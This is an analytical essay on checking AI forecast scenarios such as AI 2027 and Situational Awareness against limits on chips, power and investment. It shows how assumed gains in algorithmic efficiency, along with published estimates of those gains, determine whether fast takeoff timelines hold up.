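# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the physical checking of AI scenarios

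## Physical limits on AI scenarios and how efficiency gains loosen them

Algorithmic efficiency gains are improvements in algorithms and training data that let developers build an AI system of a given ability with less computation. Computation is the part of an AI forecast that outsiders can check, because it requires chips from a handful of factories, electricity from power plants, and money. Better software requires no new factories or power plants, so the more progress a forecaster attributes to software, the less outsiders can tell from the supply of chips, electricity and money whether the forecast is plausible.

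Many of these forecasts are narrative scenarios, which are dated stories about AI companies, their increasingly capable models and the consequences for everyone else. A well-known example, *AI 2027*, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through a series of models, Agent-0 to Agent-4, and arrives at superintelligence by the end of 2027. Such a story can be detailed and coherent but still impossible, because nobody could manufacture the machines in it by the dates it gives. A physical audit checks for this. The auditor estimates the computation behind a capability in the story, works out how many chips it would take and how much power and money they would require, and then asks whether anyone could build all this in time.

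### Turning a capability into chips, power and money

Developers use computation mainly for training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well; the biggest training runs take months. In inference, they run the finished model to answer customers or do work inside the company. Both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers, and are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single such operation on floating-point numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

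Chips differ in speed, so auditors count them in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These rates come from chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

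Converting between these units is mostly multiplication. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement on the hardware behind *AI 2027*, equates a training run of about 3×10²⁶ FLOP with 100,000 H100s working for four months. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and four months is about 10⁷ seconds, so 100,000 chips could perform about 10²⁷ operations if they never waited for data. In practice they reach perhaps a third of that, which is consistent with the forecast's figure. Dean's averages for 2024 are 1 kilowatt and $40,000 per H100-equivalent, so the cluster would draw 100 megawatts and cost about $4 billion. The owner keeps the chips afterwards, so this is not the price of one run.

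Real sites differ somewhat. According to Epoch AI, the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, and capital costs of $35 billion, or about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent. An auditor who counts only the chips' rated power can also underestimate the power needed, because a whole data center draws roughly twice as much. Errors of this size matter, but they are small compared with the uncertainty about software.

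No company uses its whole fleet for one training run. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes AI power demand as split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Dean estimates that the share of the leading company's compute devoted to training runs falls from 40% in 2024 to 20% by late 2027, as experiments take up more of it. A company's total compute can therefore grow much faster than the compute used to train its best model, so an auditor has to check which of the two a scenario describes.

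### What can be built in the time

The last step of the audit checks whether the required investment fits the scenario's timeline. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, larger investments take longer to complete. A laboratory can rent a few chips immediately and buy $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a significant upgrade to a chip factory about two. In a scenario that covers only two years, decisions companies have already made therefore determine much of the available hardware.

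Critics of fast scenarios often make the same point less formally. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* considers a 100-gigawatt computing cluster and objects that nobody can increase production of a high-end product without also increasing production of every component, each of which needs its own plans, approvals and workers. The objection is sound but does not include a number. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that training runs of around 2×10²⁹ FLOP are likely to be feasible by 2030, with power the constraint most likely to bind first and chip manufacturing next. Such a run would use about 400 times the training compute of Grok 4, so checking scenarios against physical limits does not always support the skeptics.

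Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That rate is a 1.35× yearly gain from better chips multiplied by a 1.65× gain from larger production, with chip packaging and the supply of high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks. He also expects the leading company's share of the stock to grow by about 1.5× a year. That company's own stock would therefore grow 3.4× a year, and its power demand would reach about 10 gigawatts by December 2027.

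He labels the estimates of production and distribution as relatively independent of the story. The estimates of how the company uses its chips, and of its costs and revenue, depend far more on AI advancing as quickly as it does in *AI 2027*. An auditor should keep the two kinds of estimate separate. Otherwise the check is circular, with revenue from the story's successful AI products paying for the chips that their success required.

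Growth of 3.4× a year has so far been a reasonable rate for a single leading company. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) translates this into a quadrupling of computing power in each of the two years. But part of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this limit. If the top two companies hold 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples, they hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. Keeping up 4× a year would then require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion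 in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

Growth has slowed across the industry, too. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, by Epoch AI's count of October 2026. Memory is one reason for caution about the next two years. Micron's chief executive, quoted in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, expects memory supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026. A cautious auditor could reasonably allow a scenario's leading company to grow its computing power by 2× a year instead of 3.4×, but the lower rate usually doesn't rule out a fast scenario.

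### The software term

The reason is a second quantity that multiplies the first. A newsletter essay by Epoch AI on software progress defines better software by the computation it saves. Suppose that a training method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of ability, and that researchers then find a method that needs only 10²⁴. The efficiency gain is 10×. Looked at from the other side, a developer who applies the new method to the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP gets a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP under the old one. Researchers call this larger number effective compute:

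effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

The gain may come from a new architecture, such as the switch around 2017 from recurrent networks to the transformer, or from cleaner and better-chosen data. Software progress is the growth of this gain over time. People often call it algorithmic progress, though data may account for much of it. The identity treats the gain as one number that applies equally to small and large training runs, which is a simplification.

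Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates multiply too. Suppose a scenario has an AI system that can do a research scientist's work appearing in two years, and its author believes this takes 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. That figure is a judgment, since nobody knows how much effective compute such a system requires. If physical training compute grows 3.4× a year, it grows about 11.6× over the two years. Software efficiency then has to grow by the remaining factor of about 86, or 9.3× a year. If a cautious auditor cuts hardware growth to 2× a year, or 4× in all, software efficiency has to grow 250×, or 15.8× a year.

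| Hardware growth per year | Hardware growth over two years | Software growth required over two years | Software growth required per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 16× | 62.5× | 7.9× |
| 3.4× | 11.6× | 86× | 9.3× |
| 2.5× | 6.3× | 160× | 12.6× |
| 2× | 4× | 250× | 15.8× |
| none | 1× | 1,000× | 31.6× |

The auditor has removed about two thirds of the scenario's hardware, but its author can keep the same ending and date by assuming larger gains in software efficiency. Those gains don't require a chip factory to be built, and they have no obvious lead time.

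Whether the larger number is absurd depends on how fast one thinks software can improve, and the evidence on that is very loose. The Epoch AI essay's best guess for the current rate is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That interval includes 9.3×, 15.8× and even 31.6×, the rate the scenario would require with no new chips. However, the estimate comes from a period in which compute was growing quickly, and it may not hold if compute stops growing. At the bottom of the interval, the scenario fails even with fast hardware growth, since software at 2× a year and hardware at 4× a year give only 64× in two years. Raising hardware growth from 2× to 3.4× a year multiplies the two-year total by about three, while raising software growth from 2× to 50× a year multiplies it by about 600.

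### Software progress as a residual

Growth accounting uses a similar construction. Economists measure how fast an economy's output grows, subtract the part they can attribute to more labor and capital, and call the residual total factor productivity. Many people read this residual as technological progress. Much of it may be, but it also contains everything the economists measured badly or left out, so its size depends on the quality of all the other numbers.

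Software progress is a residual in the same sense, since nobody observes it directly. Most estimates start from the training compute, measured capability and release date of past models, and the researcher attributes to software any improvement that growth in compute does not explain. Errors in the compute figures therefore end up in the estimate of software progress. For example, DistilBERT, an early compressed language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT while using about 3% of its training compute, an apparent efficiency gain of more than thirty times. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, and Epoch AI points out that the usual accounts count only the small model's training. This kind of saving also does not, by itself, let anyone build a model better than the best that already exists.

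The residual is even less constrained in a scenario than in economics. Economists measure an economy's output before they calculate how much of it labor and capital leave unexplained. A scenario's author chooses the output by choosing when the machine scientist appears, and the software term is then whatever makes the multiplication come out right. An auditor who finds that the scenario requires software gains of 15.8× a year has learned something useful about what its author must believe, but not yet whether the scenario is false.

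An auditor has good reason to include a residual for software, because software progress is real and, by most estimates, fast. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with about the same training compute. An auditor who allowed nothing for software could not explain that result. The software term could plausibly grow faster than it has. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which expects current trends in compute, investment and energy to continue, lists the automation of AI research among the most credible reasons why the future might depart from them. But it would be just as wrong to let the software term take whatever value a scenario needs. To bound it, an auditor needs evidence from outside the scenario, such as a past rate that holds up under scrutiny, or a reason why efficiency cannot grow much faster than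 the supply of chips that researchers use to find and test improvements.

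## How much growth two scenarios assign to software

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, and *AI 2027*, from April 2025, both attribute progress about equally to hardware and software until AI systems can do AI research themselves. An auditor can check the hardware half. Once AI systems can do that research, nearly all progress comes from software. In both scenarios, the step from a human-level AI researcher to superintelligence takes about a year and uses few new chips.

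### Situational Awareness

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the training compute of leading models and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude (3.2×) a year, so effective compute grows about 10× a year. He adds a third category, "unhobbling", for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples are training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, and access to tools such as a web browser.

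He applies these rates to the four years after GPT-4, up to the end of 2027. The trends give two orders of magnitude from compute and two from algorithms, or 10,000× in total. His best guess is about five orders of magnitude in total, within a range of three to six. He thinks compute will very likely grow by two orders of magnitude, using a training cluster that costs tens of billions of dollars, and could plausibly grow by three, using one that costs over $100 billion. His range for algorithms is one to three. A total of five therefore requires either the larger cluster or algorithmic gains above the trend.

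The software trend has weaker support than the hardware trend. Aschenbrenner's best data come from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and he cites an Epoch AI estimate of a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their efficiency gains, so he uses prices and published methods to infer a gain of one to two orders of magnitude over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is a quarter to a half of an order of magnitude per year, and his projection uses a rate at the top of that range.

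Unhobbling is even harder to quantify. Situational Awareness estimates that step-by-step reasoning is equivalent to a more than 10× increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems, and cites an Epoch AI survey in which such techniques typically gave gains of 5× to 30× on many benchmarks. Aschenbrenner leaves these gains out of his five orders of magnitude because they differ so much between tasks. But he thinks they are roughly as large as the gains from compute or from algorithms, and that both kinds of algorithmic progress together may account for most of the total.

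Some unhobbling does need hardware. The biggest change he anticipates is a model that can work on one problem for the equivalent of months, generating millions of tokens (fragments of words) where GPT-4 could make use of hundreds, which takes about four orders of magnitude more computation per problem. He suggests this might improve results as much as three orders of magnitude more training compute would, based on an experiment with the board game Hex in which 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking time replaced about one order of magnitude of training compute. A company that ran its models this way all day would need far more inference chips, which an auditor could count.

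*Situational Awareness* makes the larger claim about software in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner expects the chips available around 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, while a leading laboratory has a few hundred. He argues these automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude per year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude, so software efficiency would grow 100,000× in a year instead of 3.2×. If training compute kept to its old trend during that year, software would supply about 90% of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

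Aschenbrenner bases this tenfold acceleration on how effectively automated researchers would use their chips, not on how many researchers there would be. He grants that a million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster, because the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than their human predecessors. But he finds it hard to imagine that they couldn't use those chips at least ten times more effectively. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and skipping uninformative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10, and he notes that some human researchers achieve ten times as much as others with the same compute. This evidence is informal, but it comes from people who know the work.

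He also makes a rough calculation from past data. Efficiency grew about 100× in four years, while the relevant staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps 10×. He concludes that ideas were not getting harder to find fast enough to cancel out the extra effort that better AI would supply. The staff figure is his guess, and he adds that even that much growth is unclear after adjusting for quality.

A physical audit can check the figure of 100 million automated researchers, since they need chips to run on. But if the audit found enough chips for only one million, a hundredth as many, that would still be thousands of times more than a few hundred, and Aschenbrenner could keep his estimate of a tenfold acceleration, which he already calls conservative. He also describes a slower version, in which progress runs 1.5× to 2× faster in 2026–27, at least 3× faster a year later and at least 10× faster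 only in 2028–29. The delay in that version comes mainly from tasks that are hard to automate.

### The hardware in AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains much more for an auditor to check. Alongside the world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents and the leading company's growth of 3.4× a year, Dean projects that AI will need about 60 gigawatts of power worldwide by the end of 2027. About 50 of those gigawatts would be used in the United States, taking up around 3.5% of the country's power capacity. Spending on AI data centers reaches $1 trillion that year.

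Outsiders can check these figures for some kinds of error. Sixty gigawatts for 100 million H100-equivalents is 0.6 kilowatts each, less than half of what Amazon's New Carlisle site needs per H100-equivalent. Dean assumes that newer chips will do much more work per watt. At New Carlisle's efficiency, the same stock would require 160 gigawatts.

The sizes of the training runs follow from the hardware. Agent-1, which finishes training in February 2026, uses 4×10²⁷ FLOP. Agent-2 uses 2×10²⁸ by March 2027, about 1,000 times as much as GPT-4, which puts it at the top of Aschenbrenner's range for compute. For the rest of 2027 the company keeps training its existing model instead of starting a large new run, adding 10²⁸ FLOP for Agent-3 and another 10²⁸ for Agent-4.

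An auditor can reproduce the last of these numbers. While Agent-4 is in training, the world has about 80 million H100-equivalents. The company has 18% of them and uses 20% of that share for training, which comes to 2.9 million. Running at a third of their peak speed for four months, they perform about 10²⁸ operations.

Training compute grows 5× from Agent-1 to Agent-2, then only doubles between March and December 2027. The company's total compute also roughly doubles over the year, but Dean expects the company to put much of the increase into experiments.

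### The takeoff in AI 2027

During those nine months, the AI in the story goes from writing code better than any human engineer to superintelligence. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that training compute does not increase during this period. Their calculation therefore leaves out the small boost from the doubling in the compute forecast, and they say that some growth in hardware would make a fast takeoff more likely.

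They divide the takeoff by four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times faster. The company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute.
- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at all of AI research, including the choice of experiments, with the same advantages in speed and number.
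- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the company's median researcher. The gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale.
- An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human professional at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed stock of chips and no help from AI. They then estimate a progress multiplier for each milestone, which is how many times faster software progresses with AI assistance than without it. The table combines their estimates with the training compute from Dean's forecast. The dates in the second column come from the story's "racing" ending, in which the company does not slow down. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

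| Milestone | Date in the story | Authors' median date | Cumulative training compute in the story | Median human-only years to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Mar 2027 | Mar 2027 | 2×10²⁸ FLOP | 4 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Aug 2027 | Jul 2027 | 3×10²⁸ FLOP | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Nov 2027 | Nov 2027 | almost 4×10²⁸ FLOP | 95 | 250 |
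| Artificial superintelligence | Dec 2027 | Apr 2028 | 4×10²⁸ FLOP | – | 2,000 |

The median human-only times add up to 118 years, and the story fits them into nine months. The first 4 years take five months, the next 19 take three, and the last 95 take one.

This works because the multiplier rises along the way. If it grows exponentially from *a* to *b* while researchers cross a gap of *Y* human-only years, then

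calendar years = *Y* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

For the first gap, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.40 years. The second takes 0.30 years and the third 0.16, for a total of about ten months. The medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation are close, at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. Their first median is lower partly because they allow a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.

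Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story. The medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, as in the story, but the median for the whole takeoff is thirteen. Each gap could take much longer than its median but only a little less, so the median total is longer than the sum of the medians. The authors also revised their forecasts after fixing the story's dates, which they consider nearly as plausible as their medians. Their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They therefore give at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive more than seventy years after the superhuman coder if training compute never grew.

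### Years of research instead of FLOP

An auditor who wants to check the 118 years has to look at how Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at them. They give a 15% chance that the first gap doesn't exist. They give 25% to the case in which the missing skills need new training but not more computation, which would take humans about 2 years. In another 30%, the training needs more computation than the company has, and humans would spend about 5 years making it efficient enough. In the last 30%, the obstacle is a scientific problem, which they also put at about 5 years because comparable problems in game-playing AI took years but not decades to solve. Even for the case that is explicitly about computation, they give their estimate in years and don't say how many FLOP the training would need or by what factor efficiency would have to improve.

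The 19 years for the second gap come from a formula. It assumes that researchers have accumulated about 10 years' worth of work, at the 2025 pace, when AI matches the company's median researcher, and that humans would need 5 more years to reach the superhuman AI researcher. Accumulated work then grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The second gap is defined as twice as large, so the work has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. If the guess of 5 years were 10, the second gap would be 60 years. The 95 years for the last gap come from the same kind of formula, with another guess about how many such steps it contains.

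The multipliers depend on judgment and small surveys. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply several guesses, such as 1.2× to 2× for wasting less compute, get 5.8×, and settle on 5×. Extending this method to the superhuman AI researcher gives 417×, which they reject because it "feels too high". They acknowledge that this is also a reason to doubt the 5×.

For the superhuman AI researcher they rely more on two other methods, which give 26× and 24×. The first starts with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute. The authors lower this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. (Their formula gives 26%, but the error matters little compared with the other guesses.) A researcher who thinks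 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute per unit of thinking time, so progress speeds up by 30 × 22%, or about 7×. Further factors for more copies, greater talent and less diversity bring this to 26×.

The step from 25× to 250× is based on a survey of eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whom the authors know. Their median answer implied that a company whose researchers all had the best judgment about experiments would progress 3.25 times faster than one where they all had median judgment. Two such steps multiply to about 10×. The authors call the final 2,000× "a rough estimate".

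None of this shows that the estimates are wrong. Asking researchers how much compute slows them down is a sensible way to start. The published reasoning is detailed enough for others to find its weak points, but most of it can't be checked against the number of chips in the world.

The auditor could try to convert the years of research into efficiency gains. Kokotajlo and Lifland count about 11 years of accumulated research to reach the superhuman coder and about 129 to reach superintelligence, almost 12 times as much. The resulting gain depends on the returns to software research, usually written *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when accumulated research doubles. They calculate that their estimates imply an *r* of about 4, and report that Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff with methods from economics, has lowered his estimate from 2 to 1.2. With an *r* of 4, a twelvefold increase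 in research improves software about 20,000×, which is near Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude. With an *r* of 1.2, it improves software about 20×. The comparison is imperfect because Kokotajlo and Lifland's *r* also counts new abilities that the old methods might never reach with any amount of compute. Still, the 118 years between the two milestones could represent an efficiency gain of little more than one order of magnitude or more than four.

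The two supplements to *AI 2027* also give conflicting figures. Dean lists average progress multipliers of 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 for the four quarters of 2027. At a multiplier of 2,000, the three months of the last quarter amount to 500 years of human research, over four times what the takeoff forecast needs for the entire takeoff. Both versions describe the same story with the same chips and power plants, so a physical audit could not show which is closer to the truth.

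Kokotajlo and Lifland have a good reason for leaving hardware out, although doing so makes their forecast hard to audit. They point out that a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train a better AI, while a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. The long lead times for data centers and chip factories support this argument. If AI research does accelerate sharply within a single year, most of the effect in that year has to come through software.

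When they replaced the forecast with a newer model in December 2025, they added a notice acknowledging that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Their 80% intervals for the three human-only times are 1.5 to 10 years, 2.3 to 380 years, and 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. Even these intervals understate the range of possible dates, because the simulation uses a single fixed value for each multiplier.

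They also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. For the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, three forecasters gave a median of 11.5 human-only years, fewer than the authors' 19, but expected it to take one calendar year instead of 0.3. These medians imply an average speedup of about 12×, compared with about 60× for the authors. The forecasters thought the research problem was easier but still expected slower progress, so the disagreement is mostly about the speedup.

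### A test against the past

Nobody can yet compare a multiplier of 250 with data, but the early part of the curve can be compared. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines the separate forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives. Most of the critique concerns trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but one part concerns software, because the forecast also assumes that AI speeds up research before then.

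The forecast's equation steadily raises the speedup of algorithmic research from about 1.1× today to a much larger value when the superhuman coder arrives. The model then averages this speedup with a compute term that stays at 1, since better software doesn't make chips arrive faster. When titotal ran the equation backward to 2022, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecast's authors had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. To fit a speedup of 1.1× in 2025 and none in 2022, the same equation would have to reach a speedup of just 1.17× when the superhuman coder arrives.

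When titotal removed the speedups from one of the two models behind the forecast, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder moved four years later. Much of the forecast's speed therefore came from an assumption about software that did not match the forecasters' own view of the recent past.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that they made the model bad. When it first replied, the group had not examined the speedup equation in depth, and it noted that titotal's critique of the equation dealt mostly with the original version of the model. By then Lifland had a revised model that keeps the old equation as one component but also tracks the supply of research labor and the stock of past research. Its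 estimates of when a superhuman coder will arrive are about two years later.

The blogger thezvi offers a partial defense of the original model in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He was responding to a test, which titotal credits to a Reddit user, that started the model from far weaker AI systems and produced absurd results. He replied that the model was built to look forward from 2025, and that the acceleration shouldn't begin until AI can do tasks long enough to save researchers time. The same defense could apply to 2022, when AI tools saved researchers little time. But if the equation applies only from 2025 onward, earlier years can neither refute nor confirm it, and evidence for the speedup has to come from measurements of how much AI helps researchers now.

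## How fast training efficiency has improved

Any claim that AI will multiply the speed of software progress depends on a starting speed. Aschenbrenner uses half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3×. Other estimates for language models go up to about 60× a year, and the researchers who made them put little trust in the exact figures. Part of the spread is noise from small and patchy data. Researchers also use one name for two different quantities, and the highest estimates don't measure the one that matters for a scenario in which AI keeps getting more capable.

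### Two ways to measure it

The simpler method tracks how much training compute models need to reach a fixed level of capability, such as a score of 40 on an index of benchmarks. A researcher finds the first model that reached that level and each later model that reached it with less compute than any predecessor. The researcher then plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line falls by one order of magnitude a year, efficiency at that level improved 10× a year.

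This method requires no theory of how capability depends on compute. But each line usually has only a few models on it, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that this pair implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, per year.

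The other method fits one equation to all the models together. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. They took a law that earlier researchers had fitted to experiments with unchanging methods, and added time to it:

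*L* = *E* + (*A* / *N*^α) × exp[−αα′(*Y* − *Y*₀)] + (*B* / *D*^β) × exp[−ββ′(*Y* − *Y*₀)]

- *L* is the model's average loss per token.
- *E* is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers' preferred version sets it to zero, since their data could not pin it down.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.
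- *A* and *B* are constants for how much loss comes from limited size and from limited data.
- α and β are exponents for how quickly the loss falls as size and data grow.
- *Y* is the model's publication date in years, and *Y*₀ is a reference date.
- α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which better software makes each parameter and each token more useful.

At the reference date, both exponential factors equal 1, so the equation reduces to the original law. If the reference date is 2012, a 2020 model with *N* parameters performs like one with *N* × exp(8α′) parameters and 2012 software. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of exp(α′ + β′) each year, which is the rate of software progress. The equation accounts for a model's software only through its date.

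### The estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (interval 1.8× to 6.3×), usually rounded to 3×. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study of image recognition, gave a similar rate, with efficiency doubling every nine months.

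The 2024 interval turned out to be too narrow. The researchers had tried around 90 versions of the equation, and pooling the ten best gave halving times from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI has since updated the data and now gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year. The estimate is also old and covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. It leaves out post-training, which includes training on human feedback and on reasoning problems.

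Loss on old text datasets is a poor guide to what recent models can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then separated the effect of compute from that of software in two steps.

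One estimate of how fast training efficiency has improved starts with Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.1 model families. Within each family, the methods and data are nearly the same and only the training compute varies, so the differences in capability show the effect of compute alone. On average, ten times the compute raised the capability score by about 0.39 points. The most capable models at each date improved by about 0.30 points a year more than their growth in compute could explain. Getting those 0.30 points from compute alone would take about 6× as much compute, so the estimate is that training efficiency improves about 6× a year.

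This figure depends heavily on how much ten times the compute is worth, which the researchers estimated from twelve models, four in each family. Using only LLaMA 2 gives 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1× to 50×. When they estimated the value of compute from all models instead of from families, they got 2.7× a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the calculation attributes some of the software's effect to compute.

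A third study uses a more practical measure of capability, a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that, within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year, which would take about 14× more effective compute each year. Physical training compute accounts for roughly 4× of that and software for the remaining 3.5×. Their 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37×.

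The highest estimates come from fitting trend lines to data on recent models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used benchmarks. In the median trend line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16× a year. A mean with weights he chose himself gave about 60×. Taking other research into account, he expected the compute needed to fall about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

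Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve 40× in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues made similar comparisons using their own scale, with a median of 10× and a range of 2× to 400×, but put them in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, made Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year. It is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it covers all training, including post-training.

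| Source | Data | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%), later 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on 38 benchmarks | Compute's effect within model families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Same | Lines at fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× |
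| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | Compute's effect within model families | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| MIRI | Benchmark index, 2023–2025 | Lines at fixed capability | 16–60×, overall guess 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI | Existing estimates | Judgment | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Ho believes in a rate of several times a year mainly because different methods all give results consistent with it. This agreement lends the rate some support, but the methods are less independent than the table suggests. Most of the recent estimates depend on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and both estimates that use model families rely partly on Llama 3.1. An error in those inputs would change several rows of the table at once.

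### Where the estimates could be wrong

The 2024 equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can distort the estimate of software progress. Laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods also use the most data, improvements that came from the methods are attributed to the data, and the estimate is too low. But a laboratory with much better methods may use less data because it needs less to stay ahead, which makes the estimate too high.

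Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With a true growth rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less data (a correlation of −0.5). He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed the laboratories differ.

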